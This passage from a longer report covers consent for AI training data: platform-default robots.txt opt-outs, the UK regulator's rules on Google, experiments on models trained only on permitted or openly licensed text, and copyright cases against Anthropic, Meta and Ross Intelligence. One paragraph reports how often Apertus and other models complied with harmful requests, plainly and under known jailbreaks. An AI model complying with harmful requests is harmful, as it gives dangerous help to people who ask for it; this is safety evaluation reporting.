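Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. In August or early September 2026, it seems to have added a line to its customers' files that allows search and refuses AI training. Shop owners can change the setting, but about 60 percent of the Czech shops had the line in October. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84 percent. Where owners had to turn on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1 percent of any provider's sites had one.

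A block can't be treated as a deliberate refusal unless it is known who set it. The absence of a block is equally weak evidence of consent, since defaults differ and an owner who never opens the settings will appear to refuse on one platform and agree on another. Whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own reservation under EU copyright law is still unsettled.

Defaults can also change the mix of text in ways that have little to do with its quality. Longpre and colleagues expected restrictions to push web collections towards online shops, but Shoptet's default pushes Czech and Slovak collections away from them. If crawlers obey it, one product decision will remove thousands of shops from the training text available in two fairly small languages.

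Lawenda did not study news publishers separately, and large publishers are more likely to have staff who manage their robots.txt files. In every country, popular sites opted out more often than others, and 31.3 percent of the 131 German sites among the world's top 10,000 did so. But even among news sites, one owner or supplier may control many sites' files. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 26 sites tightened their rules against the AI search company Perplexity in the same month, shortly after reports that its crawler was ignoring robots.txt. They took this as a sign that publishers follow news about AI, but a single change to a shared template would produce the same pattern.

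Lawenda's counts also have limits. He formed his hypotheses after a first look at the data, and he could not see blocks that operate in a provider's network. He also started mostly from lists of sites recorded by Common Crawl, which miss many sites that refuse its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.78 percent of the working sites missing from Common Crawl's list opted out, compared with 2.94 percent of those on it.

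### The UK's conduct requirement

In October 2025, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), designated Google as having strategic market status in search. This allowed the CMA to set rules for how Google treats the publishers that depend on it. In June 2026, the CMA imposed the rules described in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

Google must let publishers keep the pages it collects for search from being used for AI training and grounding. Training includes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. In grounding, a model looks up pages when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them. If a publisher opts out of training alone, an AI Overview can still use facts from its pages through grounding, so publishers need control over both.

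| Use of a publisher's pages | Google-Extended, as of May 2025 | UK requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training Gemini for use outside search | Covered | Covered |
| Grounding answers in the Gemini app | Covered | Covered |
| Training or fine-tuning the AI features in search | Not covered | Covered |
| Grounding AI Overviews and similar search features | Not covered | Covered, page by page from March 2027 |

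Google must not lower a site's ranking for opting out. It must also credit sources clearly and show publishers how often people see and click their links in AI answers. The rules protect publishers worldwide, but only for AI output shown to users in the UK.

Google objected to much of this, arguing that control over individual pages would require constant recrawling and that a fine-tuning opt-out could make its systems worse at judging how relevant the excluded pages were. It also warned that publishers could free-ride by accepting grounding, which brings them visitors, while refusing the training that makes the product possible. The CMA found no evidence that page-level control would need more crawling, and thought Google could limit any harm to ranking. But it did not require separate choices for training and grounding outside search, so a publisher still can't let the Gemini app cite its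 articles without also letting Gemini train on them.

Google eventually told the CMA that it could exclude pages withheld through Google-Extended when fine-tuning models used only to write AI answers in search. It did not expect to need a new control for this, which suggests it could have closed much of the gap Collins described without much difficulty. The CMA expected little loss of quality, because Google has a huge index and can pay for content it needs, but the published decision includes no test results to support that forecast.

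Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI so that they could block one and allow the other. The CMA considered this about as effective as better controls but more expensive, since Google would have to crawl much of the web twice. Google may not pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but the CMA declined to stop it from using opted-out pages that appear in open datasets, reasoning that anyone can use those datasets.

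Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December 2026. Google had begun to comply earlier. In July, MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026) reported that Google was testing an opt-out in Search Console, its dashboard for website owners. On 2 December, *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) noted that Google was updating its guidance to cover new data on clicks. It is too early to know how many publishers will use the controls. Several told the CMA that AI Overviews had become too prominent to leave, and the CMA has said it may take further steps to secure a fair exchange of value.

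### The European Commission's investigation

Google plans to offer the new controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). This could help Google with the European Commission, which in 2025 opened an antitrust investigation into how Google uses publishers' content in AI answers. CBINEWS reported that the investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI.

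The Commission has so far focused on whether Google's own remedy is good enough. It sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with answers due by 28 August, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). French publishers have pressed for more since Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July. Daily newspapers complained to the French competition authority in August, according to *Google AI summaries* (Euronews, 2026). *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that five publisher groups submitted evidence to the Commission in October.

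Fines in the EU case can reach 10 percent of Google's global annual revenue. In early December, the investigation was still open, and the Commission had not announced a fine or a binding remedy.

### Why publishers have reason for doubt

Google's description of Google-Extended was accurate if read narrowly, because it named Gemini and Vertex AI and did not mention AI Overviews. But a publisher that refuses to let Google train on its articles has little reason to consider which division does the training. Outsiders can't see the boundaries between divisions, and Google can redraw them. Once DeepMind gave a Gemini model to the search division, that division could train it on pages DeepMind had to exclude, even though no publisher had changed its decision.

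Publishers also can't check whether Google keeps its promise. Access records can show whether GPTBot obeys a block, but Googlebot still visits sites that opt out through Google-Extended, and their records don't show what Google does with the pages. The CMA pointed out that separate crawlers would not fully solve this, because Google could still move text between its systems after collecting it.

A company that publishers distrust would normally lose some of its data, but publishers that stop believing Google have few options. If they blocked Googlebot, they would protect their articles but lose their search traffic. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took their last snapshot the day before Collins testified, so it can't show whether his testimony changed what publishers did.

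The UK rules let a regulator, the CMA, scrutinize Google on publishers' behalf. Google must report on its compliance every six months for the first year, and the CMA can demand internal evidence or commission an outside review. The CMA decided against requiring an independent audit at the start, which several publishers had wanted. Google also doesn't have to remove text that its models learned before a publisher opted out under the new rules. If the search division trained on a newspaper's articles while Google-Extended covered only DeepMind, the newspaper can prevent further training but can't undo the earlier training.

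## Models trained only on permitted text

Publishers' opt-outs removed half of one 160-billion-token collection at Google, but that figure doesn't show how much worse a model becomes without the text. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, measured this on a small scale in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by comparing models that differed only in whether their training data included sites that had opted out.

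### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues call the difference in performance the data compliance gap:

gap = score with all crawled text − score with permitted text only

A positive gap means that obeying opt-outs makes a model perform worse. The study measured the gap in two ways. The first trains two models from scratch, one on each collection. This is exact, but every new question about a source needs another full training run. The second starts from one model trained only on permitted text and continues its training in two versions, one of which adds some of the withheld text. This takes less compute but gives an approximation. It also resembles the position of a developer that buys a licence late in training.

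The first measure used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from web crawls. The researchers removed from one copy all sites whose robots.txt files in January 2025 blocked AI crawlers such as GPTBot and Google-Extended. This removed 8 percent of the tokens. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens, so only the mix of text differed.

On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on permitted text averaged 42.8 percent and the other model 42.5 percent. The lead came entirely from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, so it doesn't show that opt-outs improve a model. The WinoGrande scores were 57.5 and 52.2 percent, and guessing gives 50. Without that test, the model trained on permitted text averaged 41.1 percent and the other 41.4 percent. Some of the other tests were too hard for either model to show a difference.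 On CommonsenseQA, both scored between 20 and 21 percent, and guessing gives 20.

On narrower tests, however, the model trained on permitted text was worse at recalling facts that usually appear in tables, lists and databases, and at rejecting claims altered to deceive it. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical pages supply many of the tables, and that newspapers help a model reject false claims. If they are right about newspapers, the loss in rejecting false claims could grow, because reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

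The second measure showed a loss in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, once with pages from medical sites that had opted out, such as WebMD, and once without. The medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. In a shorter run, adding the pages lowered the first score slightly and raised the second by 0.6 points. Scores also differed by about 1 point when the added text was unrelated to the test, so the medical effect is probably real but not precisely measured.

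Medicine may also stand out because there was more medical text. The withheld medical sites contained about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the main withheld news sites and 1.4 billion from mathematics and science. Adding news was a weaker test of whether news matters because there was only a tenth as much of it.

### Copies of withheld news

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of news more directly by removing all the news they could find. They took 1,158 news publishers off the list of permitted sites, which removed about another 4 percent of the tokens, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model's average score was within 0.2 points of the earlier model's. It did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where one would expect newspapers to help most.

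The likely explanation is that news also appears outside news sites. In the full collection, 0.354 percent of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with an article from The New York Times. Filtering out the opt-outs lowered this to 0.267 percent, a reduction of only about a quarter. Fan and colleagues found Times articles that bloggers had reposted in full on sites that allow crawling. Some medical news originally came from university press releases, which were also available elsewhere. A model can also learn what happened in an election from an encyclopedia.

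When articles are republished on other sites, a developer gives up less by complying with a publisher's opt-out, but the opt-out is also less useful to the publisher. A robots.txt file applies only to the site that posts it, and copies of the text can appear on sites whose owners have no right to permit its use. Fan and colleagues gave their models the openings of 12,800 Times articles and measured the longest exact match between each model's output and the rest of the article. On average, that match was only 8 percent shorter for the compliant model than for the noncompliant one.

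### Text under an open licence

A developer that obeys opt-outs can still use millions of pages whose owners never gave permission. A stricter rule is to use only openly licensed text, meaning text that is in the public domain or whose licence lets anyone reuse it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*. It includes research papers, computer code, US government documents, patents, books published before 1929 and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

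Deciding which text to include took the team a lot of work. They rejected text under licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions. They also dropped whole sources because of licence laundering, in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant. For web pages, a program searched for Creative Commons notices, but it also picked up pages where the notice covered only a single photograph, so the team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those that licensed all their content. They excluded text generated by language models because nobody has established whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce text that is free to license.

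Even so, an open licence is a loose kind of consent. Someone who released a textbook under one in 2010 agreed to reuse in any medium, but probably wasn't thinking of chatbots. Many of these licences also require credit to the author, and no method yet reliably traces a model's answer to the training texts that shaped it.

Kandpal and colleagues compared the data alone by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. A filtered version of the Common Pile beat the earlier openly licensed collections on every test. FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests. The Common Pile did best on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and on ARC, which covers school science. It did clearly worse on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which covers practical household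 tasks.

This pattern fits what openly licensed text contains. Scientists and governments often publish under open licences, while few people license their notes on fishing or home repair. Honouring opt-outs has nearly the opposite effect. In Fan and colleagues' collection, it reduced the share of news and of science and technology, and raised the share of personal blogs. A developer that used only openly licensed text would lose different abilities from one that only removed opted-out text.

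Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests, with a wide lead in coding. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2.

These comparisons match the models on computing power, but they make the permitted data look somewhat better than it is, because Llama and Llama 2 date from 2023 and developers had learned a good deal about filtering and mixing text by 2025. The test against FineWeb is fairer because only the data differed, and FineWeb did better on more of the benchmarks. Scale also made a difference. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is slightly larger than Comma and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat it on most tests.

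### Apertus

Apertus, built by EPFL, ETH Zurich and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, is the largest model whose developers followed opt-outs so strictly. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. About 40 percent of the text is not in English.

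Most developers that obey robots.txt follow the rules in force on the day of the crawl. The Apertus team applied the rules of January 2025 to pages collected since 2013. They ranked websites by how much text each supplied, took the top million in English and the top million in other languages, and fetched each site's current robots.txt file. If a site now blocked AI crawlers, they removed all its pages, including the older ones. If they couldn't find a file, they kept the pages. The filter removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the tokens in other languages.

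The team also made it harder for the models to memorise what remained. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict every token. The team used Goldfish loss, which gives the model no feedback on some tokens, about 2 percent in this case, so it never learns a passage without gaps. To test this, they inserted extracts from public-domain books into the training text up to 128 times each. The finished models reproduced them no better than extracts that were not in the training text.

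The exceptions were famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also appear all over the web. The method uses the 50 tokens before each token to decide whether to skip it, so a different line break can change the choice. A model trained on two slightly different copies may then learn from one copy the tokens that were skipped in the other. This could matter for republished news, which often has small layout changes.

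The table compares the 70-billion-parameter version with three other models after post-training, using Hernández-Cano and colleagues' own measurements. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, also has public training data but no retroactive opt-out rule.

| Test (percent correct) | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 77.9 |
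| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 44.3 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Everyday scenes in 31 languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 53.0 |

Training methods and the mix of languages may account for some of the gap between Apertus and Llama, so the gap should not be read as the effect of compliance. Apertus did not have the extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers that had improved many of its rivals at mathematics and coding. Its developers also suspect that they set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, too low for the 70-billion-parameter version. That version improved on the smaller one by less than is usual for a model of its size. OLMo 2 did better in English with fewer than half as many parameters, which also suggests that these factors matter.

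Comparing the models before post-training removes one of these complications. On tests of general language understanding, Apertus 70B averaged 67.5 percent and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 67.3 percent. On tests of factual knowledge, Apertus scored 58.9 percent and Llama 66.7 percent. The two models are the same size and were trained on roughly the same number of tokens, so computing power explains little of the gap in factual knowledge. Opt-outs may explain some of it. But the small version of Apertus, which was trained under the same opt-outs, scored higher on factual knowledge than the small Llama, 56.9 percent to 53.2 percent. To isolate the effect of opt-outs, the team would have had to train a second Apertus with the withheld text included, using about 6 million hours of processor time.

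Apertus also depends more on unrestricted data than its training text suggests. In the last stage of post-training, a model built on Llama scored its answers on ordinary topics, and a Qwen model scored those on controversial topics. Other language models also wrote some of the example answers. If Meta and Alibaba trained those models on text that Apertus's rules would exclude, that text still had some influence on Apertus, much as Google's user data may have influenced Apple's models.

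The three models compared with Apertus date from 2024 and early 2025, and the leading companies have since released far more capable ones. Apertus 1.5, from 2026, added image input and the ability to reason before answering, but the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind it, claims only that Apertus is competitive with the best open models of its size. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported that Apertus had been downloaded more than four million times, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its ability to compete.

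### From small models to large ones

Fan and colleagues' experiments used very little computing power by current standards. Each model they trained from scratch took 9 × 10²⁰ calculations, using the common rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that Apertus 70B took 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7,500 times as many.

A small model may show no loss from training only on permitted text because it would have learned little from the excluded text anyway. Fan and colleagues used another model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles, with four options each. Their model trained on all the text got 28.9 percent right, and the one trained on permitted text got 27.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 89.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the small model trained on all the text scored only about 4 points above chance, which left little room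 for opt-outs to lower its score.

A model that answered most of the questions correctly could lose much more. It could also lose less, because large models learn a fact from fewer repetitions and might do so from a single reposted copy. Experiments on models with 1.5 billion parameters can't show which effect is stronger. They also provide little evidence about difficult mathematics or science, because Fan and colleagues admit their models were too weak to be tested reliably on those subjects.

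Small models are better suited to comparing data sources, and developers often use them for this, as the Laguna report describes. Both teams changed only the training data, so their results are good evidence that the opt-outs of January 2025 did little harm to models' basic ability in English, and that openly licensed text is better for teaching models about science than about daily life. A frontier developer would still need to run larger experiments on the subjects its customers care about, and repeat them as more sites opt out.

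The two kinds of permission also differ in how much text they leave. The Apertus team removed 8 percent of its English text and still had enough for 15 trillion tokens of training. Openly licensed text is much scarcer. Kandpal and colleagues repeated some sources up to six times to reach 1 trillion tokens, and up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion. At six repeats per trillion tokens, a run as long as Qwen3's would repeat some sources more than 200 times, and heavy repetition made models overfit in the music experiments in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. So a developer using only openly licensed text could not catch up just by buying more computers.

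### Old books and old prejudice

Requiring permission can also affect safety by making the training text older. Copyright expires, so openly licensed collections contain many old books and newspapers. Common Corpus, a collection from the French company Pleias, consists mostly of 18th- and 19th-century texts. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with the prejudice in these texts.

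Filters built for the modern web work badly on old print. One rated passages as more toxic if they contained many capital letters or words such as "army" and "fear". A list of banned words would have removed newspaper notices in which "bitch" always meant a female animal. Scanning errors make such filters even less accurate. Deleting everything the filters flag would waste text that is already in short supply.

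Arnett and colleagues built their own filter instead:

1. They scored 15 passages by hand, from 0 to 3, for violence and for prejudice about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability.
2. They tested several language models on the same task, chose Llama 3.1 as the closest to the human scores, and had it score two million passages in nine languages.
3. They used about 640,000 of those scores to train Celadon, a small classifier that works 40 times as fast as Llama.
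4. They added up the five scores for each passage. Passages with low totals stay as they are, those with middling totals get a written warning, and Llama rewrites the worst.

The warnings are meant to help a model reason about harmful ideas, which it can't do if those ideas never appear in its training data. The idea is sensible, but the study measured how closely Celadon agreed with Llama, not whether a model trained on the treated text is less prejudiced. Fifteen passages are also a small basis for two million scores.

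The method also conflicts with a strict provenance policy. Llama writes the warnings and the new versions, which adds text from a model trained on unlicensed data to a collection meant to avoid such data. Kandpal and colleagues excluded generated text and used conventional filters trained on modern online comments. Any of those filters applied to old books may have made the mistakes that Arnett and colleagues describe. The tests of Comma covered knowledge, reasoning and coding, so they don't show how much prejudice Comma learned from old books.

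The Apertus team reused Arnett and colleagues' scores to filter web pages in nine languages, removing the 5 percent of documents in each language that looked most toxic. Most of the scored passages came from old print, which is a poor match for modern web pages. The fixed percentage also meant that the filter removed the same share from every language, regardless of how much of its text was toxic.

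Apertus 70B had mixed results in Hernández-Cano and colleagues' safety tests. When testers asked plainly for harmful help, it complied 10.3 percent of the time, compared with 24.7 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 9.7 percent for OLMo 2. When they disguised the request with known jailbreaks, Apertus complied 36.2 percent of the time, Llama 41.6 percent and OLMo 2 25.1 percent. The team had decided not to train Apertus to resist jailbreaks, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Apertus was also worse than every commercial open model in the comparison at recognising veiled insults against social groups.

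The effect of training only on permitted text is hard to see in these numbers. On the whole set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 72B complied 10.6 percent of the time and Google's Gemma 3 27B 49.4 percent, though neither model's developer followed Apertus's rule on opt-outs. A difference that large probably comes from post-training. A developer that wants to keep dangerous pages out of its training text has to filter for them separately.

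The university researchers behind Apertus give their model away, so they also learn little about how people use it. They have no production traffic of the kind OpenAI used for its forecasts. To partly remedy this, they announced in September 2026 that Proton, the privacy-focused company behind the assistant Lumo, will pass on feedback that its users choose to give (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). These users clearly consent, but people who volunteer feedback to a privacy company are unlikely to be representative of everyone who uses Apertus.

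### Adobe Firefly

Adobe used permission as a selling point for Firefly, the image generator it introduced in 2023. It said it had trained the model on Adobe Stock, its library of licensed pictures, and on openly licensed and public-domain images. It described the results as safe for commercial use and offered business customers an indemnity covering certain legal claims over images they generated with Firefly.

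In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5 percent of the training images for Adobe's Firefly were made by AI, some with Midjourney, a rival that artists had already sued for training on their work. People had uploaded these images to Adobe Stock, which accepts AI-made pictures. Adobe replied that it checks every submission for trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names. Such a check can catch an obvious copy but can't show what the generator that made the image was trained on.

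The case resembles licence laundering. Adobe had a contract with each person who uploaded a picture, but that person could not give permission on behalf of the artists whose work had trained Midjourney. Some photographers and illustrators also objected that they had uploaded their work before Firefly existed and never expected it to train a competitor. Adobe relied on the broad terms of its stock licence and paid contributors a bonus.

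The share of AI-made images in Firefly's training set was small, and Firefly may still carry less legal risk than a generator trained on scraped pictures. Adobe's indemnity moves some of the risk of a lawsuit from the customer to Adobe, within the limits of the contract, whether or not the training set was as clean as customers assumed. It doesn't compensate artists whose style reached Firefly through Midjourney.

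## Anthropic's pirated and purchased books

Anthropic downloaded some books from pirate websites and later bought the same titles from booksellers. Three authors sued, and the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* ruled that the company was entitled to make and keep copies from the books it had bought, but not the pirated copies. The source of a text can therefore matter in court even when the words are identical.

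### Downloading, then scanning

In early 2021, when Anthropic was a few months old, one of its founders downloaded Books3, the pirated collection also cited in the lawsuits against Apple. That June the company downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It wanted a permanent central library, and it kept books even after deciding not to train on them.

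Anthropic later grew wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons, though it kept the pirated files in its library. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find another source of books. Turvey briefly asked publishers about licences, but Anthropic instead bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

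### The ruling of June 2025

Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use on 23 June 2025, before any trial. Copyright restricts copying, so a company needs a justification for each kind of copy it makes. Alsup therefore applied the four fair use factors to each kind separately.

| Copies | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Made while training Claude | Yes | Anthropic used the books to build a program that writes new text |
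| Scanned from purchased print books | Yes | Each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and then destroyed |
| Downloaded from pirate sites for the central library | No | Anthropic took, and kept indefinitely, books it could have bought |

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative". The authors complained that Claude would help produce books that compete with theirs, and he compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write. He also refused to count the fees authors might have earned by licensing their books for training. But the authors had not claimed that Claude's answers reproduced their books, and he said that such a claim would be a different case.

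JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) correctly reports Alsup's holding that companies can train on legally purchased books. It omits that he found the training itself lawful and placed the infringement earlier, when Anthropic downloaded the pirated books and put them in its library. Buying a copy later would not cancel that liability, though it might reduce the damages.

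### What the settlement cost

In July 2025 Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of everyone who owned rights in the LibGen and PiLiMi books. The trial was due in December, but in August the two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September and then retired. His successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

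The settlement covers 482,460 works, so Anthropic is paying about $3,109 for each. US law lets a copyright owner claim a fixed sum per work without proving a loss, and the range is very wide:

| Sum per work | When it applies | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
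| $3,109 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the ordinary minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. The possibility of a $72 billion award explains why Anthropic would settle even after winning on training, though a jury would have been unlikely to award anything close to that much, and an award that large might not have survived an appeal. The authors had reasons to settle too. Anthropic had already asked an appeals court to stop the case from proceeding as a class action, and each author would have found it hard to sue alone.

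Owners had claimed 440,490 of the works by April. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan, who subtracted $122 million in legal fees and other costs and divided the rest among the claimed works. She got $3,127 per work, slightly more than the gross figure because nobody claimed the other 9 percent. Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force generally split this equally with the publisher, leaving them about $1,564 per work. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million.

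Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, so fewer than one in fourteen led to a payment. Some were duplicates, and others were books whose owners had not registered them with the US Copyright Office in time to qualify for the class. Several authors objected to this rule because they lost the money when their publishers failed to file a form. They can still sue over the excluded books, but without timely registration they would usually have to prove their actual losses, which may be small.

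The agreement releases Anthropic only from claims about what it copied before 25 August 2025. Owners can still sue over Claude's answers or any later copying. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. It does not have to destroy any model, although one objector asked for that. About 100 authors and publishers who left the class have filed their own lawsuits.

AP (2026) described the money as payment for using pirated books to train Claude. Anthropic denies part of this, and told the court that it did not train any commercially released model on any portion of LibGen or PiLiMi. Its statement does not cover Books3 or models used only for research. If the statement is accurate, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion for two collections that it never used to train its commercial models, although its researchers may have learned from experiments with the books which text was worth buying.

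Payments were due to continue through September 2027, but several people appealed in August 2026. Two of the appeals come from groups of lawyers who want a share of the fees, and these should not delay the authors' payments. A third comes from an author who objects to the exclusion of unregistered books, and Writer Beware reported in early September that it could delay the payments substantially.

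### A kind of harm that nobody proved

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because he thought these authors had made the wrong arguments. He wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

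Chhabria favoured the market dilution argument. A model trained on romance novels can write thousands of new ones without copying a sentence from the originals. If readers buy those instead, a human novelist who used to sell 10,000 copies might sell 8,000. Courts have usually looked for harm from copies that replace a particular book, and would not count those 2,000 lost sales. Chhabria thought courts should count them, because no earlier technology could produce so much competing work from the books it copied. He criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren for missing this difference in scale.

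The authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution. They argued instead that Llama could repeat their text and that they had lost licence fees. The first argument failed because experts could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words of any of the authors' books. Chhabria rejected the second as circular. A critic who fairly quotes a novel owes no fee, so the novelist can't cite the missing fee as evidence that the quotation was unfair.

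Proving dilution would be difficult. Plaintiffs would need to show that sales fell, that AI-written books caused the fall, and probably that this would not have happened without training on copyrighted books. A developer could reply that a model trained only on permitted text would also write passable romance novels. Fan and colleagues' method of comparing models trained with and without the disputed text could help settle that point, but only the developer could run the experiment on a model of the relevant size.

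Meta's win did not fully settle the question of piracy either. Chhabria treated the downloads as part of the training they were meant for, whereas Alsup had judged Anthropic's library separately. But Chhabria left open a claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them, which a company that bought the same books would not face. Meta used torrent software, which commonly uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest.

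How a company gets its data could cause legal trouble in other cases too. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it scraped their sites and bypassed technical barriers. US law treats bypassing such barriers as a separate offence from copying, so a ruling that training is fair use might not be a defence against that claim.

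### Thomson Reuters against Ross

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training. It decided for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, and against Ross Intelligence, the start-up that had done the training.

Ross had about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright, and wanted a program that would find the right passage when a lawyer typed a question. It trained the program in three steps:

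1. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. It based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a case.
2. The contractor labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" ones were most often those that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote.
3. Ross used the memos to teach the program which passages answer which kinds of question.

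Ross's program showed users passages from the opinions, never the headnotes. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Writing for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross used a rival's material for a very similar purpose, advertised its product against Westlaw and won over some of Westlaw's customers.

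The court also had to decide whether headnotes are original enough for copyright. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect a phrase if there are only a few ways to express the idea. The objection has some force because Westlaw tells its editors to follow the court's language and to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible, which doesn't leave them many ways to state a point of law. The question matters less for novelists, whose originality nobody disputes.

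### When lost licence fees count as harm

The Third Circuit's treatment of licensing is more important for other developers. The trial judge had already held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough (Ballard Spahr, 2025). The appeals court, as quoted by Mills, found that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly ...". Thomson Reuters had not sold such licences to others, but it had trained its own search tool on the headnotes, and the court took this as evidence that the headnotes had value as training data.

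Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. Their objection that counting them would be circular is logically sound, but courts have long handled this problem by counting fees only in markets that exist or are likely to develop. Evidence of such a market has grown since 2025, because more publishers now sell training licences.

Mills goes too far in concluding that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Ross also lost because it was building a direct competitor, and the court did not say that a licensing market alone would have decided the case. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that the material in Ross's case was less creative than in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that the competition was more direct.

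The judges also stressed that Ross's program was not generative. It could only return existing passages, so Ross couldn't argue, as Anthropic had, that it used the text to make something new. This distinction helps chatbot developers when courts consider the purpose of the use, but it may hurt them when courts consider the effect on the market. Claude, unlike Ross's program, can produce large numbers of competing books.

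Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, where many AI companies are incorporated and can therefore be sued, but not judges in California, where many of the other AI cases are. Authors may therefore prefer to file in Delaware.

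The US Copyright Office had taken a position close to the rights holders' in May 2025, a month before the two California rulings. In a report on generative AI training, it concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It accepted the theory of market dilution and said that lost licence fees should count against fair use where licences are available or likely to be. It also said that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh against a developer but should not decide the case alone. The report, released as a pre-publication version, is only advice to courts. The White House dismissed the head of the office the day after its release.

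### Three European cases

European law has no general fair use defence, and courts there have focused on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

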